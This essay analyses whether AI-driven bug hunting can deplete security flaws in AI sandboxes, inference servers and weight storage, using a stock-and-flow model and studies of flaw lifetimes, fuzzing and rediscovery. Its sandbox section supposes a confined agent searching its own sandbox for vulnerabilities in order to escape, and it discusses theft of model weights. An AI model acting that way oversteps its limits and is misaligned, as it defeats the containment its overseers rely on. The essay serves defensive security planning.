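# Can automated bug hunting make AI sandboxes and weight storage secure?

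## What it would mean for a system to run out of security flaws

A security vulnerability, or security flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Until recently, searching for vulnerabilities was slow work for specialists, but AI models can now do it without human help. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that more than twice as many vulnerabilities were published in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

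In principle, this speed could help defenders more than attackers. A defender who finds a flaw can remove it for good, so a fast and persistent search might leave attackers with little to use. The result depends on how many flaws a system has and how quickly new ones appear. It matters a great deal to companies that build advanced AI models, because they rely on software to confine those models and protect them from theft.

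### Sandboxes, inference servers and weight storage

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the code or AI agent inside it can reach. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. Because these commands can do damage, developers put agents in sandboxes during training, testing and everyday programming work. The sandbox's limits depend on ordinary software: the operating system that separates programs, the filter on network traffic, and any helper service the agent needs. A flaw in any of these could let the agent read files outside the sandbox, reach the internet, or take control of the machine running the sandbox.

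Unlike most software, whose attackers must first find a way in, an AI sandbox has its potential attacker inside from the start. If the AI is skilled at finding vulnerabilities, it can look for them in the sandbox itself. Lbath and colleagues list containing such a system among the field's open problems.

An inference server is the software that loads a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and uses them to answer requests. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The server accepts input from strangers while it has access to these weights, which are the developer's most valuable files. A flaw could expose one customer's requests to another, or let an outsider run programs on a machine that holds the weights.

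Weight storage means the machines, keys, access rules and hardware that hold the weights and control who can copy them. A flaw there could let an intruder or an unauthorized employee take a copy. The developer can fix the flaw afterwards but cannot recall the copy, so one successful attack may defeat the system's purpose.

These systems also differ in the size of their attack surface, the part of a system's code that an attacker can reach, and this difference matters a good deal. An inference server that accepts images, documents and many model formats has a large attack surface, while a storage service that answers a few kinds of request from a few machines can have a small one.

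What counts as a flaw depends on what the operator wants to prevent. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a server that translates internet names into addresses. Answering queries from anyone is correct behavior for a public server but a vulnerability in one meant for local use. An operator can therefore add a flaw to a sandbox without changing its code, by connecting it to the wrong network.

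### The stock-and-flow model

The stock of flaws is the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in a system at a given time. The introduction rate is the number of vulnerabilities that new code, updates and configuration changes add per year. Depletion is a lasting fall in the stock that occurs because people find and fix flaws faster than these changes add them.

Many older models of vulnerability discovery left out the introduction rate. They came from software reliability engineering, where a program starts with a finite number of defects and testers find them in proportion to how many remain. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, considers this adequate for stable software but not for systems that change every week, and adds an inflow:

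dU/dt = η − d − χ

Here U is the stock and η (eta) is the introduction rate. The letter d stands for the rate of discovery. The last term, χ (chi), covers flaws that disappear without anyone having noticed them, because a developer deleted or rewrote the code they were in. Discoveries depend on how much there is to find:

d = k × λ × U

The search rate λ (lambda) is how intensively people search relative to the stock of flaws. AI multiplies this rate by a factor k.

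If developers add no new flaws, the search eventually eliminates all the existing ones. If they keep adding flaws, the number remaining falls until discoveries and unnoticed removals together eliminate flaws as fast as new ones appear, then levels off. A faster search lowers that level but does not bring it to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gains 12 new flaws a year, that nobody removes a flaw without first discovering it, and that the yearly search rate is 0.2, so searchers find flaws at a yearly pace of one fifth of the undiscovered stock. The stock settles at 60, where searchers find 12 flaws a year, as many as are added. The average flaw stays undiscovered for five years. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the search rate rises to 2, the average flaw stays undiscovered for six months, and the stock settles at 6.

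In the first year of the faster search, people would find about 59 flaws instead of the usual 12. After two years, about 7 flaws would remain, and the yearly number of finds would be close to 12 again. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the surge that follows when models uncover years of accumulated flaws a "discovery boom". In the model, such a boom ends by itself, but the stock stays low only as long as the faster search continues. If the owners return to the old search rate, the stock climbs back toward 60.

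### From a known flaw to a fixed machine

The stock counts only undiscovered flaws, so a flaw leaves it once found but remains in the software until the maker fixes it. If each fix in the example takes 100 days, about 3.3 known flaws are open at any time (12 a year, times 100/365 of a year). That number is the same before the search speeds up and after the boom ends, because the system gains 12 flaws a year in both periods. It is much higher during the boom, and about 26 known flaws would be waiting for fixes 100 days after the faster search begins.

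A delay of one hundred days between report and fix is realistic for some software. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes vulnerability reports to vendors, and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. They also cite an earlier measurement in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability.

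A fixed delay is realistic only if the people who write fixes can take on any amount of work. Faghani instead assumes that their capacity is limited, so a backlog grows whenever valid findings arrive faster than they can handle. In the same invented system, suppose a team starts with no backlog and can complete 20 fixes a year, comfortably more than the 12 it needs in the long run. With the tenfold search, 120 findings a year arrive at first. The backlog peaks at about 40 after 16 months, and the team needs almost seven years to clear it. Speeding up the search by any factor above about 1.7 would have overloaded this team at the start.

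Faghani also simulated networks of 260 connected systems, with search running at one to ten times the normal speed. Backlogs grew as search sped up. The inputs are synthetic, and Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, not a measurement of real organizations. In a network with central hubs and eightfold search speed, doubling the fixing capacity gave an average risk score of 0.66. Segmentation, which means cutting the links along which an intruder could move between systems, gave 0.83, and the two together gave 0.62. So even within the model, Faghani's suggestion that segmentation may reduce risk more than faster fixing in such networks should be treated with caution.

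After the maker publishes a fix, there is a further delay, called the patch gap, before it is installed on a given machine. This gap is dangerous because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. IAPS says that attackers can start on vulnerable systems while operators are still working out which machines to update, and that hospitals and public utilities struggle most because they have few staff and cannot easily interrupt their services. According to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, large organizations sometimes need more than half a year to install a client-software patch on 90% of their computers. In the invented example, a machine with a patch gap of 30 days would have about one publicly known flaw at any time.

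Earlier modeling suggested that defenders benefit most from installing patches faster. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, estimates that adopting patches five times faster could cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%. It also estimates that if people could write attacks and patches instantly but installed the patches no faster, 30% more systems would be exposed on the hundredth day than without that ability. An AI developer is better placed than a hospital to patch quickly, because it runs its own sandboxes and weight storage and can choose to install a fix the day it appears. But it still has to wait for the fix when someone else maintains the flawed software.

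### Few flaws and none

A fall from 60 undiscovered flaws to an average of 6 would make a system much harder to attack for most purposes, but the system would probably still have some flaws. If new flaws arrive at random, and each has the same chance of discovery regardless of the others, the number left at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. The chance that none are left is e raised to the power of minus the average, which is about 0.25% for an average of 6.

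Now consider a much smaller system, with the same search rate but only one new flaw a year.

| New flaws per year | Yearly search rate | Average stock | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 60 | practically zero |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 61% |

Neither change achieves much alone. Searching ten times faster gives the large system a 0.25% chance of being clean, and the small system has a 0.7% chance without the faster search. Together, the two changes give 61%. The large system would need a search 120 times faster than at the start to reach the same chance. A smaller system therefore benefits more from faster search than the speedup alone would suggest, so it matters how much code stands between an agent and the outside world, or between a thief and the weights. If each fix takes 100 days, known but unfixed flaws lower the small system's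 chance of being clean from 61% to about 46%.

The example keeps the search rate the same for both systems. Faghani makes the rate proportional to the attack surface, so a smaller system gets less searching. The opposite seems more likely when an owner decides where to direct an AI audit, since the same budget covers a small body of code more thoroughly.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because not every flaw lets an attacker through a boundary, and designers often arrange several barriers so that one flaw is not enough. If only one in ten of the flaws in the large system would be enough for an escape or a theft, the average number of such flaws after the tenfold search is 0.6, and the chance that none exists is about 55%. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) similarly distinguishes vulnerabilities from attacks. It cites estimates that attackers have used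 only 2.6% to 6% of the vulnerabilities with a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. That share is low partly because attackers had little time, though, and AI may change it.

The figures may also be too hopeful, and this seems to me the more serious problem.

The simpler example assumes that every flaw is equally likely to be found, but real flaws vary from obvious to very subtle. In a Cambridge dissertation, Ozment criticizes models of vulnerability discovery for leaving such assumptions unstated or unmet, particularly the assumption that discoveries are independent of one another. Suppose that 10 of the 12 yearly flaws are easy, so that the fast search finds them at a rate of 2, and that the other 2 are subtle, with a search rate of only 0.05. In the long run, 5 easy flaws and 40 subtle ones would remain, for a total of 45 instead of 6. The owners would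 still see a boom in discoveries followed by a quiet period, as in the simpler example.

### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

Security researchers were debating how many flaws there are to find long before AI was used to look for them. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier discussed whether the US National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it finds or keep them for espionage. He argued that the answer depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, defenders can find most of them, and each fix probably deprives an attacker of a vulnerability they could use. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those found by one side does little to reduce the other side's collection.

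Schneier thought that there are many flaws, that some are much easier to find than others, and that when one person finds a flaw, someone else often finds it soon afterwards. How often this happens has to be measured. Because flaws are often rediscovered, Schneier favored fixing almost all of them, even if there are many.

A few months later, Dan Geer, then a security officer at an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, took up the question in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014). He argued that removing one flaw from six is a substantial improvement, but removing one from six thousand makes no detectable difference. Geer believed flaws were scarce enough that the US government should offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market, then publish them all so that software makers could fix them. If flaws were dense, the same policy would only raise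 costs for taxpayers and software companies. He added that code written by machines might change the analysis, but he could not tell in which direction.

In the stock-and-flow model, the density of flaws depends partly on how fast they are found. A system with 12 new flaws a year and a search rate of 0.002 holds 6,000 flaws, and each fix is as futile as Geer feared. With a search a thousand times faster, it holds 6. Faster search can therefore move software from Geer's hopeless case to the hopeful one without any change in how it is written. Whether AI can speed up the search that much, for subtle flaws as well as easy ones, is an empirical question.

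Some researchers doubt that any search would be enough. Spring argues, largely from Rice's theorem, that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice. The theorem is that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. Spring concludes that organizations should put their effort into distributing patches quickly and building systems that withstand attacks. The advice is sensible, but the theorem does not show that a particular program contains many flaws, and it leaves room for proofs about particular programs. Spring acknowledges that such proofs are easier when programmers develop the code and the proof together.

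Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos offer a more literal proof that vulnerabilities can be infinite. They wrote a 622-line program that starts with 11 vulnerabilities and generates a new module with 5 more each time it runs. After k runs there are 11 + 5k, which has no upper limit. The obvious objection is that they built the program for this purpose. They reply that their proof concerns whether the vulnerabilities exist, not where they came from. That is fair, but a program designed to produce flaws is little evidence of how many there are in a sandbox or a storage service.

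A position between these camps fits the three AI systems better. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016), a post on a security firm's blog, holds that flaws are sparse within a heavily studied program such as the browser Chrome, but that the world has so much code, changing so fast, that fixes do not noticeably reduce the total number of flaws. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether a particular sandbox can run low on flaws even if software in general never will. Geer (2019) quotes a rough estimate from the security company Veracode of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. At that density, a system of ten million lines would hold about 1,000 vulnerabilities, and one of 20,000 lines about 2. The estimate covers only what Veracode's methods detect, so the true numbers could well be higher.

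Capable AI searchers have not settled the dispute over whether vulnerabilities can be depleted. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay, argues that they can. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws. The essay openly labels this figure a guess, based on the view that most severe flaws are easy to spot once someone reads the right code. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, still considers it unknown how abundant vulnerabilities are. Schneier calls code without any vulnerabilities an impossible goal but thinks code without easily findable ones is achievable. Lbath and colleagues call depletion an open question and have so far seen no sign of it in the code whose age they could determine.

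Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed estimating their number with a method from wildlife biology. If a first hunt removes 78 frogs from a pond and an equally long second hunt removes 57, the decline implies that the pond held about 290 at the start. Patches remove flaws in much the same way, so Geer suggested that a steady rate of patches over the years might mean that flaws are too dense for patching to deplete.

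The frog method assumes that no new frogs arrive between hunts, but software usually gains new flaws between searches. In the invented example, researchers find 12 flaws a year whether the system contains 60 or 6, so a steady stream of patches could mean that many flaws remain or only a few. To tell which, a researcher has to know when each flaw entered the code, then check whether finds among the old flaws decline while the search effort stays the same.

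## OpenBSD and the early attempts to measure depletion

Researchers began dating flaws in this way in the early 2000s, when people still did most of the searching. They wanted to know whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities made software safer. If it did, the flaws in a given version of a program should become harder to find as the version aged.

### A search for decline in four operating systems

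Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for such a decline in ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities. He studied single releases instead of whole products. A release ships with a fixed set of flaws, so as long as patches add no new ones, the number can only fall. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. After cleaning the data, he had 1,391 vulnerabilities in widely used programs.

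Rescorla counted the flaws found in each quarter after release for four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). He fitted a straight line to the counts, then an exponential curve, which would be the right shape if people found a constant fraction of the remaining flaws in each period. Neither showed a significant decline. The lines sloped downward for three of the four systems, but with only 39 to 111 flaws per system, chance could explain the slopes. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

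Pooling all the data gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, the time in which people would find half of the flaws. Rescorla regarded this as a best case. Programs released late in the period could not yet have any old flaws, so the pooled data exaggerate the decline. He concluded that the evidence for depletion was very weak and that the data were also consistent with no depletion.

This matters for anyone who finds a flaw and has to decide whether to report it. A report leads to a fix, but it also tells attackers about the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, followed by the same public attacks that a report would have caused. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if

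p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_private is the cost of the secret attacks, and C_public is the cost of the attacks after publication. If secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, p has to be above 80% for reporting to be worthwhile. If flaws are so plentiful that searching does not deplete them, p is close to zero, and reporting does more harm than good.

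Rescorla also worked through the best case for reporting flaws, in which attackers eventually find every flaw. A report then only brings the harm forward. If future harm counts for 3% less with each year of delay, a flaw that attackers find first must do about 12% more damage than a reported one to justify the report. He thought that much extra damage unlikely, because secret attacks tend to be discovered within about a month, while published flaws stay unpatched on many machines for much longer. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery, but made an exception for research into automatic discovery.

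The argument depends on the harm done by publishing flaws, and Rescorla noted that the result may change for a software maker who can fix a flaw without revealing it. An AI company can do this with code that only it runs, such as its own weight storage service, where no unpatched copies exist elsewhere. For shared components, such as the operating system under a sandbox, publishing a fix can still reveal the flaw to attackers while some copies remain unpatched.

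Rescorla's critics questioned whether the data could show depletion. Oliver Friedrichs, a manager at the security company Symantec, objected on a security mailing list that Rescorla did not know how closely anyone had examined the software. A steady rate of discovery could hide depletion if more people searched as flaws became scarcer. Rescorla acknowledged the problem. He measured effort only by the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

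Later work confirmed that these counts depend heavily on effort. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Work on the encryption library OpenSSL intensified after Heartbleed, a severe flaw, was discovered in 2014, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a project may have few known vulnerabilities because it puts little effort into finding them.

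### Fifteen versions of OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They reasoned that if reports did not decline even there, a decline in less careful projects was unlikely.

They used the project's security page and four public databases to collect 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. The period covers fifteen versions, from 2.3 to 3.7. For each flaw, they read earlier versions of the source code to find when it first appeared. This method is much more reliable than using a list of affected versions, which often omits old ones.

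Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, and Ozment and Schechter call these foundational. At least 61% of the lines in version 3.7 had not changed since version 2.3, so the old code was not obviously worse than the new. Half of the foundational flaws reported during the study took more than 2.6 years to find. The true median is probably longer, since some flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

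Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A separate trend test found no significant decline until the end of the sixth year. That may help explain why Rescorla found so little decline, since two of his four systems had been on the market for only about three years.

Ozment and Schechter also tried seven models from software reliability engineering, but only one fitted the data acceptably. Using that model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. They also estimated that reports had slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42 days. The number of remaining flaws is much less certain than the slowdown, because they extrapolated it from the one model that fitted.

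Like Rescorla, they had no measure of search effort. If people had lost interest in OpenBSD, reports would have fallen even without depletion. Their counts by version allow a partial check. People reported 22 flaws in code added after version 2.3 during the first eight release periods, and 31 during the remaining seven. So people were still finding flaws in OpenBSD while reports of flaws in the older code halved. But there was much more new code to search by then, and searchers may have shifted their attention to it.

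Ozment and Schechter's way of counting may have made the decline look steeper than it was. When an outside supplier fixed several undisclosed flaws in one update, they had to count the update as a single vulnerability. But they also gave OpenBSD no credit for new protections that made the remaining flaws less harmful.

The choice of OpenBSD limits the result more, because its developers had audited the code extensively before version 2.2 and fixed many flaws without reporting them. Few software makers work like this. The study is good evidence that a careful project can reduce the number of flaws in code it doesn't otherwise change, but it provides little evidence about ordinary products.

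Shi, Zou and colleagues (2022) extended the record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which covers 263 flaws in OpenBSD. The number of known flaws per line of code fell with almost every release. In newly added code, however, it rose and fell without clear improvement, so the gains came mainly from repairing old code. These results favor building a sandbox from code that has been thoroughly searched for flaws and rarely changes.

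Part of the long decline is an artifact of timing, though, because people had 22 years to find the flaws in a release from 1998 but only about a year for one from 2019. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that recent releases may contain more flaws than their figures show.

### How long flaws survive in open-source code

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied eleven open-source projects other than OpenBSD, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium, the code on which the Chrome browser is based. They collected 5,914 CVE records with their fixes and used each project's history to estimate when the flaws had entered the code. They checked the method on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known.

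The average flaw survived for about four years. In Chromium it was about two years, and in OpenSSL about seven.

The ages closely followed an exponential distribution, with many flaws fixed young and steadily fewer fixed at greater ages. The stock-and-flow model produces the same pattern if new flaws arrive steadily and each one is equally likely to be found in any given year. An average of four years corresponds to a yearly search rate of about 0.25, close to the 0.2 in the invented example. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that within a project, memory errors lasted about as long as other kinds of flaw. They concluded that all the flaws in a project seem about equally hard to find. But the data could still be missing a group of very subtle flaws, because a flaw nobody has found has no CVE record.

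The average age of flaws when they were fixed rose by about 43 days a year. This could be good news, if developers were adding fewer flaws and searchers were working through the old ones. It could also mean that developers were adding flaws as fast as ever and the flaws were getting older only because the code was. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the pessimistic explanation is more likely, because the distribution stayed exponential, and its shape should have changed if searchers had been catching up.

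They did find, encouragingly, that flaws tend to be younger than the code around them, and that in some projects, such as Chromium, the gap is widening. The oldest parts of these programs may be approaching the point where searchers rarely find any flaws.

Fuzzing, an automated search that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures, had already had several years to affect these figures. Open-source projects widely adopted modern versions of it from about 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers to uncover a burst of very old flaws at first, and the average age of discovered flaws to fall later as fuzzers caught new ones early. They tested this on memory errors in the Linux kernel, which fuzzers are well suited to find, and saw no such pattern.

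The history of the kernel's USB code may explain why. A researcher reported a batch of flaws there in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team then found more with a new technique. Each improvement in the tools exposed flaws in code that people had considered thoroughly tested. CVE records also miss many of the fixes that result from fuzzing. One fuzzer had led to more than 3,000 fixes in the kernel, most without a CVE record.

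### The rising cost of each new flaw

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much more a fuzzer finds when it has more computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated the results for thousands of machines without renting them. For each doubling in the number of machines, they halved the time of every event in their recordings, as though the machines could share progress instantly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so they would need more computing power than this method estimates.

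A fuzzer running on twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time. In a set of 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

Each doubling of the number of machines running a fuzzer uncovered roughly the same number of new flaws, so each further flaw required exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that no longer finds anything with 25,000 machines running for a month. It switches to 2.5 million machines, finds five more critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

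The reason is that some flaws are far less likely than others to show up on a random input. Böhme and Falk express the expected number of flaws found after n inputs as

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where pᵢ is the chance that one random input triggers flaw i, and the sum runs over all the flaws. Imagine a program with ten flaws that one input in a million triggers, ten that one in ten million triggers, ten that one in a hundred million triggers, and so on. After ten million inputs, the fuzzer has found practically all of the one-in-a-million flaws, about six of the one-in-ten-million flaws, and one of the one-in-a-hundred-million flaws. Every tenfold increase in inputs adds about ten more.

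This is partly good news for a defender, because an attacker with the same fuzzer and a similar budget will find very little that the defender has missed. The danger comes from attackers who search differently, since a flaw that is almost impossible to trigger at random may be easy to find by another method.

An AI auditor that reads source code can notice a missing check in a few lines, even if only one input in a trillion would make the program fail. The probabilities that Böhme and Falk measured for fuzzers are therefore a poor guide to which flaws an AI will find hard to detect. An AI auditor can also keep a record of what it has read and move on to the next file, whereas a fuzzer in their mathematical model draws inputs at random without remembering earlier ones.

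Even so, a similar law could apply. AI models do not give the same answer every time, so each audit has some chance of finding a particular flaw, and the formula works equally well with audits in place of inputs. A hundred audits have a 99% chance of finding a flaw that turns up in 5% of audits, but only a 1% chance of finding one that turns up in 0.01%. If most flaws are the easier kind, a company can find nearly all of them at a reasonable cost. If the chances are spread over many orders of magnitude, as they seem to be for fuzzing, the cost of finding each further flaw will again grow exponentially.

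Flaws seem very likely to vary in how hard they are to find, since a flaw may be visible in one function or depend on how several distant parts of a program interact. Each new model would then find many flaws at first and fewer as the audits continued, until a better model made some of the hard ones easy to find. The same thing happened with successive fuzzing tools in the kernel's USB code. An AI company would therefore gain little by repeating an audit indefinitely with the same model, and would have to start again whenever a stronger one appeared.

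### A flaw from 1998

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD's network code that could crash the operating system. Niels Provos, who had added the flaw in November 1998, tells the story in *The day after the zero-days* (2026), an article on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Provos had been finding vulnerabilities for about thirty years. He had reviewed the code before adding it, and the flaw remained for 27 years in a project known for its scrutiny. He considers this good evidence of what careful human review can miss.

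Provos later reproduced the find with his own open-source tool and three other models, one of which had publicly available weights. He estimates that an audit costs between tens and a few hundred dollars. These repeats were easier than the original search because he already knew that the program contained such a flaw. Still, they fit Böhme and Falk's finding that rediscovering a bug by fuzzing takes little computing power.

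The find is consistent with the decline that Ozment and Schechter measured. Version 2.3 came out in May 1998, six months before Provos added his code, so the flaw was not among the 87 reported flaws they tracked or the roughly 42 they estimated were left. Even if it had been, one late discovery would not be surprising, because they never said that the old flaws had run out.

A flaw that lasted 27 years fits a little less well with the idea that all flaws are equally hard to find. If OpenBSD's flaws had the same four-year average lifetime as those in the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, about one in 800 would last that long. Ozment and Schechter traced 101 flaws to versions 2.3 and 2.4, both from 1998, and the chance that at least one of those would last 27 years is about 12%. One such flaw could therefore be bad luck, but several would be strong evidence that human reviewers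 had been overlooking a kind of flaw that AI can find.

The find does show that OpenBSD's network code still had flaws after a long decline in reports. Ozment and Schechter had counted ten flaws in one part of that code by 2005, and people kept auditing the system for another two decades. They measured a decline in the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. A new method can reveal others, and we can't tell how many from the low number of reports beforehand.

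A single flaw also can't show whether AI is depleting the rest. According to Lbath and colleagues, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old became several times more common in 2026, but a faster search would at first cause such a rise whether few or many flaws remained. A better test would keep the search effort constant by auditing one version of OpenBSD repeatedly with the same model, and then use a stronger model to see how many flaws the first had missed.

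## How often two searchers find the same flaw

Comparing what two searches find in the same code can also show who gains from an audit. A defender's fix hurts an attacker only if the attacker had already found the flaw or would have found it later. Security researchers call it rediscovery, or a collision, when two parties find the same flaw independently.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. A defender finds and fixes 40 of them, and an attacker has found 30. If each has found a random sample, the defender will have fixed about 40% of the attacker's flaws, or 12, leaving the attacker with 18. A defender who fixed 80 would leave the attacker with about 6.

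Schneier and Geer both relied on this reasoning in 2014, but neither had good figures for how often rediscovery happens. Two research groups published measurements in 2017, and one group's rate was about twice the other's.

### Two studies from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American policy research organization, studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. They obtained a private group's records of 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection is a fair substitute for what a skilled attacker might hold.

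The records cover 2002 to 2016. Three analysts worked out when the group had found each flaw, then searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for signs that someone else had made it public. Each analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They counted a flaw as public even if the person who posted it thought it was an ordinary bug.

Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over all 14 years. Flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

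The yearly figure of 5.76% probably understates how often flaws were rediscovered. If flaws become public at a constant rate and stay secret for 6.9 years on average, about 13% become public each year. The 5.76% is a median, and the rate varied so much between periods that the standard deviation was larger than the median. Ablon and Bogart had good enough dates to estimate lifetimes for only 127 of the exploits.

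Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records instead. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the software's maker published a fix. They looked only at flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity flaws.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws reported more than once | Share |
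|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures replace an earlier estimate of 15% to 20% a year, which Herr and colleagues gave in July 2017. They then learned that Google's automated fuzzing system had created some of Chrome's duplicates by itself, and that others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They rechecked the records by hand and published the lower figures in October.

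The study's count still leaves out some true duplicates. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the study could detect rediscovery only between the first report and the fix. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that this period could be as short as seven days in open-source projects. The records were also incomplete. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

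The second study probably found more rediscovery because its searchers had more in common. In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart compared a private group with the public, and they suggest that the two were looking for different flaws with different techniques. Fuzzing, for example, often finds different flaws than reading code does. In the second study, many of the people reporting flaws in Chrome and Firefox were competing for the same rewards, and two people who found a flaw with the same free fuzzer counted as a rediscovery. The length of observation cannot explain the difference. RAND's researchers followed flaws for years, while the software makers' records usually cover weeks or months, which should have made the second study's rate lower.

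RAND's comparison is closer to the situation of a company worried about a skilled attacker. It suggests that ordinary public bug hunting left most of such an attacker's collection intact for years. But RAND had no records from a rival group, so it used public disclosures as a proxy for what a government's adversaries might find, an assumption it calls weak. Two intelligence agencies' discoveries might overlap more with each other than with the public's. Herr and colleagues mention some evidence from a leak of US National Security Agency hacking tools. Others had already found one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and the affected product's maker had fixed it. Five flaws are too few to give a reliable rate.

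Neither study supports the extreme case in Rescorla's argument, where rediscovery almost never happens. At 5.76% a year, about 45% of flaws would be rediscovered within ten years, still well short of the 80% needed to justify reporting in Rescorla's example. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chromium and Firefox, is more favorable to reporting. It uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concludes that finding and patching them makes attackers' searches harder.

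### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked animals in a second catch. With software, two searchers examine the same version of a program without sharing results. Geer's frog method could give a wrong estimate if new flaws were added between searches, but these two searches can take place on the same day, in code that nobody is changing.

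Say that one searcher finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first searcher has found 12 of the other's 30 flaws, or 40%. If that searcher is equally good at finding all the other flaws in the program, then their 40 flaws are also 40% of the total:

N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so 42 remain that neither has seen.

This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. If the program has 100 flaws, the number on both lists could easily vary by chance from 8 to 16, and the estimate would range from 150 down to 75. Larger searches reduce this error, but they do not help if both searchers have the same habits.

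If 50 of the 100 flaws are easy to find and the other 50 are too subtle for either searcher, both will find only easy ones, and about 24 flaws will be on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which is the number of easy flaws. The searchers have found 46 different flaws and would conclude that 4 are left, when there are 54.

The 2017 bug records suggest that flaws do differ this much, or at least a lot, in how easy they are to find. About 20% of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome had more than one duplicate report, compared with about 6% if every flaw had been equally likely to attract duplicates. In Android the share was about 30%, compared with 12% under equal chances. A mixture of easy and difficult flaws is the more natural explanation, though some flaws may have collected more reports because their fixes took longer. Herr and colleagues also suggest that rediscovered flaws may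 be the easier ones.

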